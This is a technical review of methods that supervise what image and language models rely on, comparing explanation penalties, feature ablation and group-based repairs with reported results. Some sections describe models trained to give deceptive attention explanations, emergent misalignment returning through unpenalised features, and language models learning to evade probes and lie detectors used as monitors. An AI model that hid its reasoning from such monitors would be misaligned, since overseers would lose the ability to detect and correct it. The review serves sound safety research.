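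A gaze map also differs from a radiologist's box. Radiologists look at healthy areas to rule out disease, so a bright spot in the map need not mark evidence for the diagnosis. Giving each scan another patient's gaze map would help separate the value of the individual maps from that of a general preference for certain parts of the chest, as shuffled boxes did for the bird photographs. The same test would be worth running on the faces, which Boyd and colleagues had aligned so that the eyes, nose and mouth were always in similar places. One average map for all the faces might have worked nearly as well.

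## Supervising what language models rely on

In text, an annotator can highlight the words that justify a label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, called the highlighted phrases rationales and used them to train a program to classify film reviews as positive or negative. This was ten years before Ross and colleagues proposed the input-gradient penalty.

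### Annotator rationales

One of the researchers highlighted phrases in 1,800 reviews, eight or nine per review on average. For every phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review without it, called a contrast example. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine with the score $w \cdot x$, where $x$ records which words occur in the review. With $v$ for the contrast example and $y$ equal to 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, they added the requirement

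$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v) \geq \mu .$$

Deleting a highlighted phrase must therefore lower the classifier's confidence by at least $\mu$, although training penalizes violations rather than forbidding them. The left side of the constraint is an occlusion score. The method sets a minimum influence for relevant words, whereas the input-gradient penalty reduces the influence of irrelevant features.

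Suppose the phrase is "the romance was enchanting", and "the" and "was" also occur elsewhere in the review. Deleting the phrase then removes only "romance" and "enchanting" from $x$. If their weights are 0.1 and 0.3 and $\mu$ is 0.5, training has to raise the sum of the weights by 0.1.

Adding rationales to 1,600 training reviews raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Training on the highlighted phrases alone did worse than training on reviews with those phrases deleted, so the rest of the text also contained useful evidence. The 200 test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain shows that the model learned better from limited data, not that it resisted a shortcut.

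### Group names in hate-speech detection

Hate-speech classifiers often react to words such as "Muslim", "gay" or "black" whatever the context, because these words are common in the hateful posts used for training. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, penalised the importance of 25 such words in BERT, a transformer language model. If $s$ is the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate", the importance of a word $w$ is

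$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[s(x_\delta) - s(x_\delta \setminus w)\big].$$

Here $x_\delta$ is the text with the words around $w$ replaced by alternatives from another language model, and $x_\delta \setminus w$ is the same text with $w$ masked. Training adds $\alpha\,\phi(w)^2$ to the loss for every group name $w$ in the text.

When importance is averaged over contexts, the classifier can still use a name in combination with other words. Suppose a name adds 2 to the score when it appears next to an insult, which is one context out of eleven, and subtracts 0.2 in the other ten. Its average importance is zero, so there is no penalty. Plain occlusion, which masks the name only in the original text, would give a penalty of 4 (before weighting) for the text with the insult.

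Kennedy and colleagues trained on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab. They tested on other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the group names and presumably no hate speech. The results, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Training | Share of hateful posts found | F1 on posts | Accuracy on articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Group names deleted from all texts | 60.1% | 63.4 | 89.8% |
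| Plain occlusion penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.7% | 64.1 | 89.4% |
| Averaged penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.0% | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Averaged penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 69.4% | 66.7 | 90.1% |

With the stronger averaged penalty, the share of articles wrongly flagged fell from 22% to 10%, while F1 changed by less than the variation between runs. Deleting the names reduced false alarms just as much, but the model missed more of the hateful posts. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, deleting the names raised accuracy on articles only from 92.3% to 92.5%, while the penalty raised it to 95.4%.

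One weakness of the article test is that a program that never flagged anything would score 100%. The F1 scores rule out that extreme, but nobody tested whether the classifier still recognised hate speech from a new source. The penalty also doesn't control what the classifier uses in place of the names. Words such as "poisoned" and "infection" entered the 20 most important words, as one would hope, but so did "stayed" and "ought".

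### Attention weights trained on human highlights

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" contradicts "A dog is sleeping in his bed". Models often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote the hypotheses left patterns in them that hint at the label.

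Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used explanations that annotators had given for about 550,000 such pairs. They turned each explanation into target attention weights $d_i$, shared equally among the words it mentioned or highlighted. BERT makes its prediction from the representation of a special marker at the start of the text, so they supervised the attention weights $a_{h,i}$ from that marker in the last layer:

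$$L = L_{task} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i (a_{h,i} - d_i)^2 .$$

An attention head is one of several sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel. Supervising three of the twelve heads worked better than supervising all of them, perhaps because the heads serve different functions.

As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights within each sentence. Average accuracies were:

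| Test | Ordinary | Human targets | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Pairs from that source that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 79.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| MNLI, a different dataset | 72.4% | 73.3% | 71.4% |

The gains are small but statistically significant, and they are averages over 25 runs. Shuffled targets hurt performance, so the content of the annotations clearly mattered. Shuffling within each sentence kept the total attention on the premise the same, so the gains did not come merely from making the model attend to the premise.

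Accuracy also rose from 56.8% to 58.4% on HANS, a test on which simple rules about sentence structure fail. It did not rise on the very difficult ANLI test, where both models scored about 32%, no better than guessing among three labels. On MNLI, supervision closed only 5% of the gap between accuracy on that dataset and accuracy on the training source. Either most of that gap has causes other than what the model relies on, or this kind of supervision does not fully correct what the model relies on.

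### Comparing explanation losses on new datasets

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared 18 explanation losses, combining three kinds of explanation with six ways to measure its distance from human highlights. The explanations were the gradient multiplied by the input, attention weights, and scores from a separately trained explainer. They trained one set of models on short film reviews and another on inference pairs, then tested both sets on data from other sources. The table gives accuracy for reviews and F1 for inference:

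| Explanation and distance | Short film reviews (training source) | Amazon products | Restaurants | Long film reviews | Inference, training source | Inference, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient × input, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient × input, ranking | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
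| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Learned explainer, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

All the review models scored about the same on the training source, but they ranged from 75% to 97% on the long film reviews. The ranking loss, which only requires highlighted words to score above the others, did best on the new inference data but made the review models worse. A developer who looked only at scores on the training source could easily choose a harmful loss without noticing. In one case, though, Joshi and colleagues used accuracy on ordinary validation data to choose the gradient with absolute error for later experiments, and it was among the better methods on the new reviews.

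These results are less certain than Stacey and colleagues' because each is an average of only three runs. The ordinary model's accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which is larger than most of the gains on those reviews.

Joshi and colleagues also tested contrast sets, in which people had edited texts slightly to change their meaning. Models with ordinary training classified both the original film review and its edited versions correctly in 73.9% of cases, compared with 81.5% for models trained with a loss that used the gradient with absolute error. On inference pairs, the same loss raised this figure only from 16.8% to 17.5%. The higher F1 on new inference data therefore did not come with clearly better handling of small changes in meaning.

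Individual highlights may not be necessary for reviews. With the gradient and absolute error, a general list of emotional words worked about as well as individual highlights on the three new review sources (92.0%, 94.1% and 95.8%). The list worked less well on artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling negation or typing errors, where only one of the models trained with it failed less often than the ordinary model.

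### Do attention weights explain a model?

Attention supervision can improve a model whether or not attention explains its predictions. The dispute over explanation started with Jain and Wallace, who found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest weights to zero and often had to remove many before the prediction changed. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, object that the researchers in both studies changed the weights after training. No model had produced the altered weights, so nobody would have relied on them as explanations.

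Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained models to produce misleading weights themselves. If $m$ marks the forbidden words and $\alpha$ holds the attention weights, they added the penalty

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^T m),$$

which is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as they get all of it. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender was a useful shortcut. A recurrent network reached 96.4% accuracy with the gender words and 93.3% without them. Ordinary training put 50.3% of the attention on those words. With the penalty, that share fell to 0.08% while accuracy stayed at 96.4%, so the network was still using gender.

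Three graduate students each looked at 50 predictions with the attention weights highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They trusted the manipulated highlights almost as much as the originals (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4).

The networks kept their accuracy in two ways. Recurrent networks passed information from a forbidden word to its neighbours before computing attention. In a task where pronouns alone determined the label, more than 99% of predictions were still right after the researchers set the pronouns' attention weights to zero. A simpler network that couldn't pass information between words made the forbidden words' vectors longer. Attention multiplies each vector by its weight, so a weight of 0.005 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight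 of 0.5 on a vector of length 1.

Hiding the evidence sometimes lowered accuracy. When the task was to judge a film review and the whole review was forbidden, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, while BERT's stayed at about 91%.

A developer trying to repair the model might use the same kind of penalty, so low attention to the gender words is not evidence of a repair. The manipulated Grad-CAM maps have the same problem. Bastings and Filippova see no compelling reason to use attention to find the words most relevant to a prediction, since saliency methods are designed for this. But attention can still be a useful training target, as it was for Stacey and colleagues, if accuracy on new data and a shuffled control support the claim.

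### Removing internal features during fine-tuning

Highlights work poorly for faults that no particular word expresses, such as a general tendency to give harmful advice. Newer methods act on a language model's internal values during fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the internal values at each word as a sum of a few features from a long list. Each feature has a direction $W_j$ in the model's internal space and an activation $z_j$ that measures how strongly the feature is present. People or another language model can label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

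Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025, which removes the directions of unwanted concepts while the model trains, for example to prevent gender bias. Because the unwanted concept is unavailable, training has to lower the loss by other means. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, apply this idea to predicting which patients will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Models can exploit templates, separators and standard phrases in the discharge notes. Mu and Chen replace the internal values $h$ at one layer with

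$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{j \in \text{artefacts}} z_j W_j$$

and train only the layers after it. Subtracting the unwanted features leaves the rest of $h$ intact, including anything the autoencoder failed to describe.

This improved on ordinary fine-tuning of the same models. The test notes came from the same collection as the training notes, so the comparison doesn't show how well the models would work at another hospital. The method also depends on another language model to label which of 8,192 features are artefacts. If that model labels a medically useful feature as an artefact, the model being trained loses that evidence.

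### Penalising internal features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) use a penalty instead of removal to target emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 32 layers, to give bad financial advice. Afterwards, 40% of its answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned, compared with none before.

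To find the features responsible, they compared the original model with the misaligned one and listed the features whose activations had changed most. They kept those that could cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned one. This left 20 features. They then fine-tuned the original model again with the loss

$$L = L_{task} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+}\max(z_k - z_k^{base},\,0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\max(z_k^{base} - z_k,\,0)^2\Big],$$

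where $z_k^{base}$ is the feature's activation in a frozen copy of the original model. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.5 in the original model, a rise to 0.8 adds 0.09 to the sum, while a fall to 0.3 adds nothing.

A moderate penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 21%. A much stronger one reduced them to 2.8%, but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one worked better, reducing misaligned answers from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, as the task required.

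The same 20 features also worked when the fine-tuning data came from other fields, such as health or law. Across six fields, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by 4%. The method gave a better trade-off than four alternatives, including penalising any departure from the original model's outputs and steering the model at run time without changing its weights. Penalising random features did not work, so the choice of features mattered.

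But misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs (passes through the data), even with strong penalties. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the internal values at the penalised layer with those of the original model, the misalignment disappeared, so it must have passed through unpenalised features in that layer. They found new features there that could control misalignment, and penalising these as well kept it lower. The model could thus satisfy the original penalty and still become misaligned, much as an image network can satisfy a saliency penalty and still use the shortcut.

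### Whether training spoils the signal

If a model can learn to evade a penalty, the signal behind the penalty may stop working as a monitor. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz discussed training on interpretability signals in "The Most Forbidden Technique" (2025).

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested the concern on a language model with one billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input, here to detect toxic answers. In one experiment, they used preference training: the model produced five answers to each prompt and learned to prefer the one with the lowest probe score to the one with the highest. In another, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with supervised learning and added the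 probe's score to the loss. They then measured how well three kinds of probe still detected toxicity: those used in training, held-out probes, and new ones trained on the finished model.

| Training | Toxic answers | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, ordinary text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
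| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

Preference training with probes reduced toxicity from 23% and left the probes accurate, and more accurate than training with a text classifier did. The supervised penalty made the probe used in training slightly less accurate, which suggests some evasion, but a new probe worked as well as the original had before training. The difference may be partly because the supervised loss sends gradients through the probe, so training can directly adjust the model's internal values to lower the probe's score. In preference training, the probe only ranks finished answers.

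The evidence is thin because Wehner and Fritz trained each model once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, where the supervised penalty's benefit amounts to three answers. Other studies that they cite found more evasion. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models can learn to evade simple linear probes during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs, though some other probe designs resisted evasion. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training models with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up.

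Another precaution is to read the signal from a frozen model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to retract or correct its own false claims. Probes graded each correction from the internal values of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its reward by changing its own. It could still learn to write text that the probes graded too highly.

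The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. The rest came from finding and correcting claims as the system ran, which also relied on probes. The labels for training the probes came from an external grader with web search, which independently checked whether the claims were true.

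Toxicity is also easy to check from the text. Probes would be more valuable for detecting deception, because deceptive answers may look fine. But for the same reason, researchers would have fewer independent ways to notice that training had made a probe unreliable.

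## Annotation costs, tuning and other ways to repair a model

To supervise explanations, someone has to annotate part of the training data and choose how strongly to penalise unwanted explanations. The same effort could go into editing the shortcut out of the data or collecting examples that contradict it. Supervision is worth the effort only if it repairs the model better than these alternatives, or works where they are unavailable.

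### How few and how coarse the annotations can be

In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO, using boxes around the objects, which take less work to draw than exact outlines. Their energy loss is minus the share of a map's positive attribution that lies inside the box, so, like Faruqui and Dubey's later penalty, it does not require the map to fill the box. They compared it with an L1 loss, the absolute difference between map and mask, which does require the map to fill the box.

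With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs), the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23.0 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. The boxes also did not need to be precise when training used the energy loss, which worked almost as well with boxes enlarged by up to 50%. Enlarging them clearly hurt training with the L1 loss, which then trained the network to highlight the extra background.

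These figures describe only the maps. Better maps usually came with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary test photographs, because an object's surroundings help identify it there, as they do in training. Rao and colleagues therefore also used Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. In their version, every landbird in the training and validation images is on land and every waterbird is on water, while the test images contain all four combinations. They annotated 1% of the training images.

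They trained the networks on two tasks, naming the bird and naming the background. Bird and background always match in training, so both tasks have the same training labels and only the masks differ. The table shows how often the prediction followed the bird when bird and background did not match. The network is a B-cos model, a type designed to give an exact contribution for every pixel.

| Test images | No masks | Masks favour the bird | Masks favour the background |
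|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 43.4% | 56.1% | 37.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 37.2% | 40.4% | 29.8% |

This comparison serves the same purpose as a random-annotation control. Reversing the masks changed the results by 19 and 11 points, so the content of the annotations mattered. But the repair was far from complete. Rao and colleagues report a gain of 12.7 points for waterbirds on land, which they treat as the worst group. Landbirds on water did worse both before and after the repair, and accuracy on them rose by only 3.2 points.

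With a standard network, supervising maps of the last layer worked better than supervising pixel-level maps. Supervising last-layer maps raised accuracy from 53.7% to 60.7% on waterbirds on land and from 39.6% to 56.1% on landbirds on water, while supervising pixel-level maps lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 47.9%.

Masks can also reduce the number of labelled examples a network needs. When Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel except the four corners of their toy colour images, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. Penalising the corners had the opposite effect when there were few examples, because the network then had to learn the harder rule. A mask that blocks an easy shortcut may therefore increase the data needed.

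### Masks made by software

Software could remove most of the cost of annotation. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes methods that find image backgrounds with segmentation tools, which divide a picture into objects and regions, and then penalise the model when its explanations highlight those backgrounds. However, a general segmentation tool has no information about the task, so it may mark the lawn instead of the dog.

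Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action: Jointly ALIGNing Predictions and Explanations*, therefore train a second network, the masker, together with the classifier. Their method, ALIGN, first trains the classifier alone for a while and then alternates between the two. With $f_y$ for the probability of the correct class and $M$ for the mask, the masker's main loss is

$$\big(f_y(x \odot M) - f_y(x \odot (1-M)) - 1\big)^2 .$$

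The first term of the mask's loss is smallest when the classifier gives the right answer a probability of one from the marked region and zero from the rest of the image. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier's loss then includes the difference between its Grad-CAM map and the mask.

Hong and colleagues tested this on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections with the same five classes. Accuracies on test images from the training collection were:

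| Masks | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 85.6% | 80.3% | 99.95% | 81.8% |
| Segment Anything, a general segmentation tool | 85.5% | 77.7% | 99.80% | 79.7% |
| ALIGN | 86.9% | 80.2% | 99.98% | 82.5% |

Hong and colleagues write that training with the general tool's masks worked better than training without an explanation loss, but accuracy on these collections fell every time. When they trained on one collection and tested on another, ALIGN was the best of five methods in 8 of 12 cases and worse than ordinary training in the other 4. Across all 12, it beat ordinary training by an average of 1.3 points.

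A more basic weakness is that the masker learns only from the classifier, with no outside information about which feature is the intended one. If the classifier recognises pneumonia by a hospital's token, the token is the region that makes it most confident, so the masker's loss rewards marking it.

A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can supply some of that information. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, use one for imitation learning, in which a network learns to drive a car or move a robot arm by copying recorded demonstrations. The method has four steps:

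1. The vision-language model looks at 25 frames of a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that might appear.
2. An object detector finds these objects in every frame and tracks them.
3. The vision-language model picks the objects that matter for the recorded action, for example a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement.
4. The software puts a blurred spot on each chosen object, plus fainter and wider spots where it was in the previous four frames.

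Training adds $\lambda \lVert (1-g) \odot \psi^2 \rVert_2$ to the loss, where $g$ is the resulting map, scaled from 0 to 1, and $\psi$ denotes the network's last feature maps. This term penalises activity outside the spots whether or not that activity influences the action, so training needs no saliency map of the network.

In a driving simulator, the average driving score, which combines progress and safety, rose from 47.8 to 62.4 on routes from the training data and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new routes. The method also scored about two points higher than six methods that use recordings of where human drivers looked. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts, compared with 8 for ordinary imitation. The difference was largest when distracting objects were in view.

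Most of the simulator gain depended on the spots from earlier frames. Without them, the scores were only 49.8 and 16.0. Gong and colleagues suggest that earlier frames make up for objects the detector misses. They report no test with shuffled maps, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right objects rather than from a general penalty on activity. Their method also evaluates each object only when the set of visible objects changes, so it can miss the moment when a pedestrian already in view steps off the pavement.

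### Choosing the penalty weight

When the validation data contain the same shortcut, tuning by validation accuracy favours a penalty too weak to remove it. Suppose the two-feature pneumonia model is trained with a penalty $\lambda w_s^2$ on the token's weight. For any $\lambda$ below 0.044, the token keeps the larger weight and the model still follows it. Above 0.044, the lung sign has the larger weight and the model follows that instead, which repairs the model but lowers validation accuracy from 90% to 80%.

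Ross and colleagues' 2017 rule of matching the sizes of the penalty and the log-loss avoids this problem. In this example, the model trained without a penalty has a log-loss of 0.25 and a token weight of 2.20, so the two terms are equal at

$$\lambda = \frac{0.25}{2.20^2} = 0.052 .$$

That is barely enough to repair the model. A value 20% lower would leave the model following the token, so there is much less room for error here than in their own test.

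It also matters when the two terms are compared. Ross and colleagues compared their initial sizes. After training, the penalty has shrunk the token's weight, and in this example the penalty is at most about a fifth of the log-loss for any value of $\lambda$. A developer therefore could not make the terms match at the end of training by raising $\lambda$.

A weight that works well for one loss or annotation budget does not carry over to another. On VOC and COCO, Rao and colleagues tried weights around $10^{-5}$ for a squared penalty in the style of Ross and colleagues, and around $10^{-3}$ for the energy loss. When only 1% of the images had boxes, they multiplied the energy loss's weight by 100 to keep its influence the same. On Waterbirds, they fixed the weight in advance and deliberately used validation images with the same shortcut as the training images. Their modest gains there are therefore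 closer to what a developer could expect than results tuned on images without the shortcut.

The obvious solution is to validate on images that contradict the shortcut, but there may be very few of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that this scarcity made tuning unreliable for the repair methods it compared. With ten such images and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 10}$, or about 14 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gains in this field.

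### Editing the shortcut out of the data

A developer who knows the shortcut can often remove it from the images or randomise it. Deleting the affected images is the simplest option and worked well on Rieger and colleagues' skin lesion images. Replacing backgrounds or pasting the token into scans of healthy patients keeps more of the data, but these edits must leave the evidence for the label intact.

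Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses what happens when the edits cover only some of the shortcuts, or when some edits damage the evidence. In a simplified linear model, every feature has a strength, and an image is classified correctly if

$$s_{core} + \sum_{agree} s_j - \sum_{mislead} s_j > 0,$$

where the sums run over the shortcuts that the edits have not covered. Suppose the lung sign has a strength of 1.5, the token 2.0 and the camera view 1.0. A scan on which only the token misleads is classified correctly, because 1.5 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 0.5. If the developer edits out the camera view, the sum becomes −0.5 and the model gets this scan wrong. Removing one shortcut has made the other more harmful, an effect known as Whac-a-Mole. The worst case, in which both shortcuts mislead, still improves from −1.5 to −0.5. Editing out the token instead would be enough, since the lung sign outweighs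 the camera view.

Damaged edits matter more while other shortcuts remain. If the core feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, and the remaining shortcuts have a total strength $R$, the model tolerates a share of damaged edits up to

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}} .$$

A strength of 1.5 corresponds to $p = 0.82$. The limit on damaged edits is 14% when the token is edited out but the camera view is left in, and 50% when both are edited out. Damaged edits do more harm when the data have no noise, because the model can then learn to fit every example. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single damaged edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, although penalising large weights restored some tolerance.

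Alavi's procedure, PEEL, proposes edits, measures how much each one changes the model's output, and retrains the model on those with a substantial effect. One version finds candidate edits by comparing images the model gets wrong with images it gets right. Given a library of the exact edits behind each benchmark, it beat the methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a benchmark with two shortcuts. With edits that software generated from scratch, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact edits. The second result is more realistic because a developer facing an unfamiliar fault has no such library.

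### Group labels and the last layer

Other methods need no masks or edits, but they do need counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land. A group here is a combination of label and shortcut, so Waterbirds has four. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \mid g\big] .$$

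During training, it gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss, so someone must label the group of every training image.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that retraining only the last layer may be enough. They trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy on test images was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but were giving the background too much weight. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) therefore keeps the trained network, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. This applies the balanced-data repair of the two-feature model to the final weights only, and it takes minutes.

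The table compares worst-group accuracies on standard benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" correlate with the label "contradiction", and in CivilComments, mentions of particular groups of people correlate with the label "toxic".

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
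| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice (extra weight on a first model's mistakes) | Validation data, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Training on a balanced subset | Training and validation data | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | Validation data, for training and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

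Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field use group-labelled data for tuning, and argue that anyone who has such data should also train on them. The argument also applies to explanation penalties, because a developer with enough counterexamples to choose a penalty weight probably has enough to retrain the last layer, which requires no masks. The penalties have a clearer advantage when there are no counterexamples, as in Rao and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, although they repaired much less in that case.

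Retraining the last layer can also reduce a model's reliance on properties, such as texture, that aren't confined to one part of an image. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures with altered textures. On pictures in which shape and texture conflict, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on the altered pictures raised the share to 81%, so retraining the last layer corrected only part of the reliance on texture.

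Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on the skin lesions with coloured patches. They created the missing group by pasting patches onto some of the cancer images.

| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
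| Cancer, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The network found many more cancers but raised more false alarms. It also still seemed to use the patches, since some of the internal features that DFR kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. After retraining, the network was much more accurate on lesions with a patch, whether harmless or cancerous. It may have learned to tell pasted patches, which appeared only on cancers, from real ones. If so, the counterexamples introduced a new shortcut.

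DFR can only reweight features that reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observe that networks sometimes discard important features before then. Retraining on features selected from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Comparisons under scarce data

Benchmarks like Waterbirds come with plenty of labelled counterexamples for validation. Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods in conditions closer to those in a hospital, with little data and a very strong shortcut that also appeared in the validation images. The methods were group DRO, DFR and three that use explanation techniques. P-ClArC, the projection that Anders and colleagues used, removes a feature's direction from the network's internal values. RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to that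 direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation changes images slightly to flip the model's decision, then adds the changed images to the training data.

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It was also the only one of the five that needed no group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels automatically by sorting saliency maps with SpRAy, but SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. Their results are good evidence for using explanations to repair a model, but they provide little evidence about annotation masks, because none of the five methods supervises a saliency map.

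### Whether debiasing also moves the saliency

Debiasing a model without supervising its saliency maps might still change the maps. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues tested this in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps* (2025), using networks that detect smiles in photographs of faces. They selected the training images so that smiling correlated with wearing a necktie or, in a second experiment, a hat. After applying several debiasing methods, they measured how much of the saliency lay in a rectangle around the necktie or hat. They measured bias as the gap in error rates between people with and without the item.

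Adjusting the threshold for "smiling" did not change the saliency maps, because the threshold is applied after the network computes its score. Such a method can even out the error rates while the score still depends on the necktie. Fine-tuning the network for fairer predictions reduced the gap and also moved saliency away from the necktie, although the training did not use saliency maps. RR-ClArC and a related method moved saliency the most and also reduced the gap, but they lowered accuracy somewhat.

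Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that fairness and saliency are linked in both directions. The evidence supports this for methods that change the network, and for items with a fixed place in the image. In Viviano and colleagues' X-ray tasks, where the shortcut affected the whole scan, saliency maps and performance were largely unrelated.

### Which method suits which situation

Alavi notes that nobody can, in general, identify a shortcut without outside information, because two explanations of the same training data may differ on which feature is reliable. The choice of method therefore depends mostly on what the developer knows and which examples are available. In the table, "separable" means that the shortcut has its own pixels or words.

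| Shortcut | Counterexamples available | No counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Known and separable | Retrain the last layer on balanced data, or use group DRO if all training data have group labels | Edit the shortcut out or randomise it; if clean edits are impossible, combine masks with perturbations |
| Known but spread out | Retrain the last layer or more of the network; masks are unlikely to help | Change the property everywhere, for example by converting images to greyscale, or collect counterexamples |
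| Unknown | Study the model's mistakes on them, and give similar training examples more weight | Collect data from another source before choosing a method |
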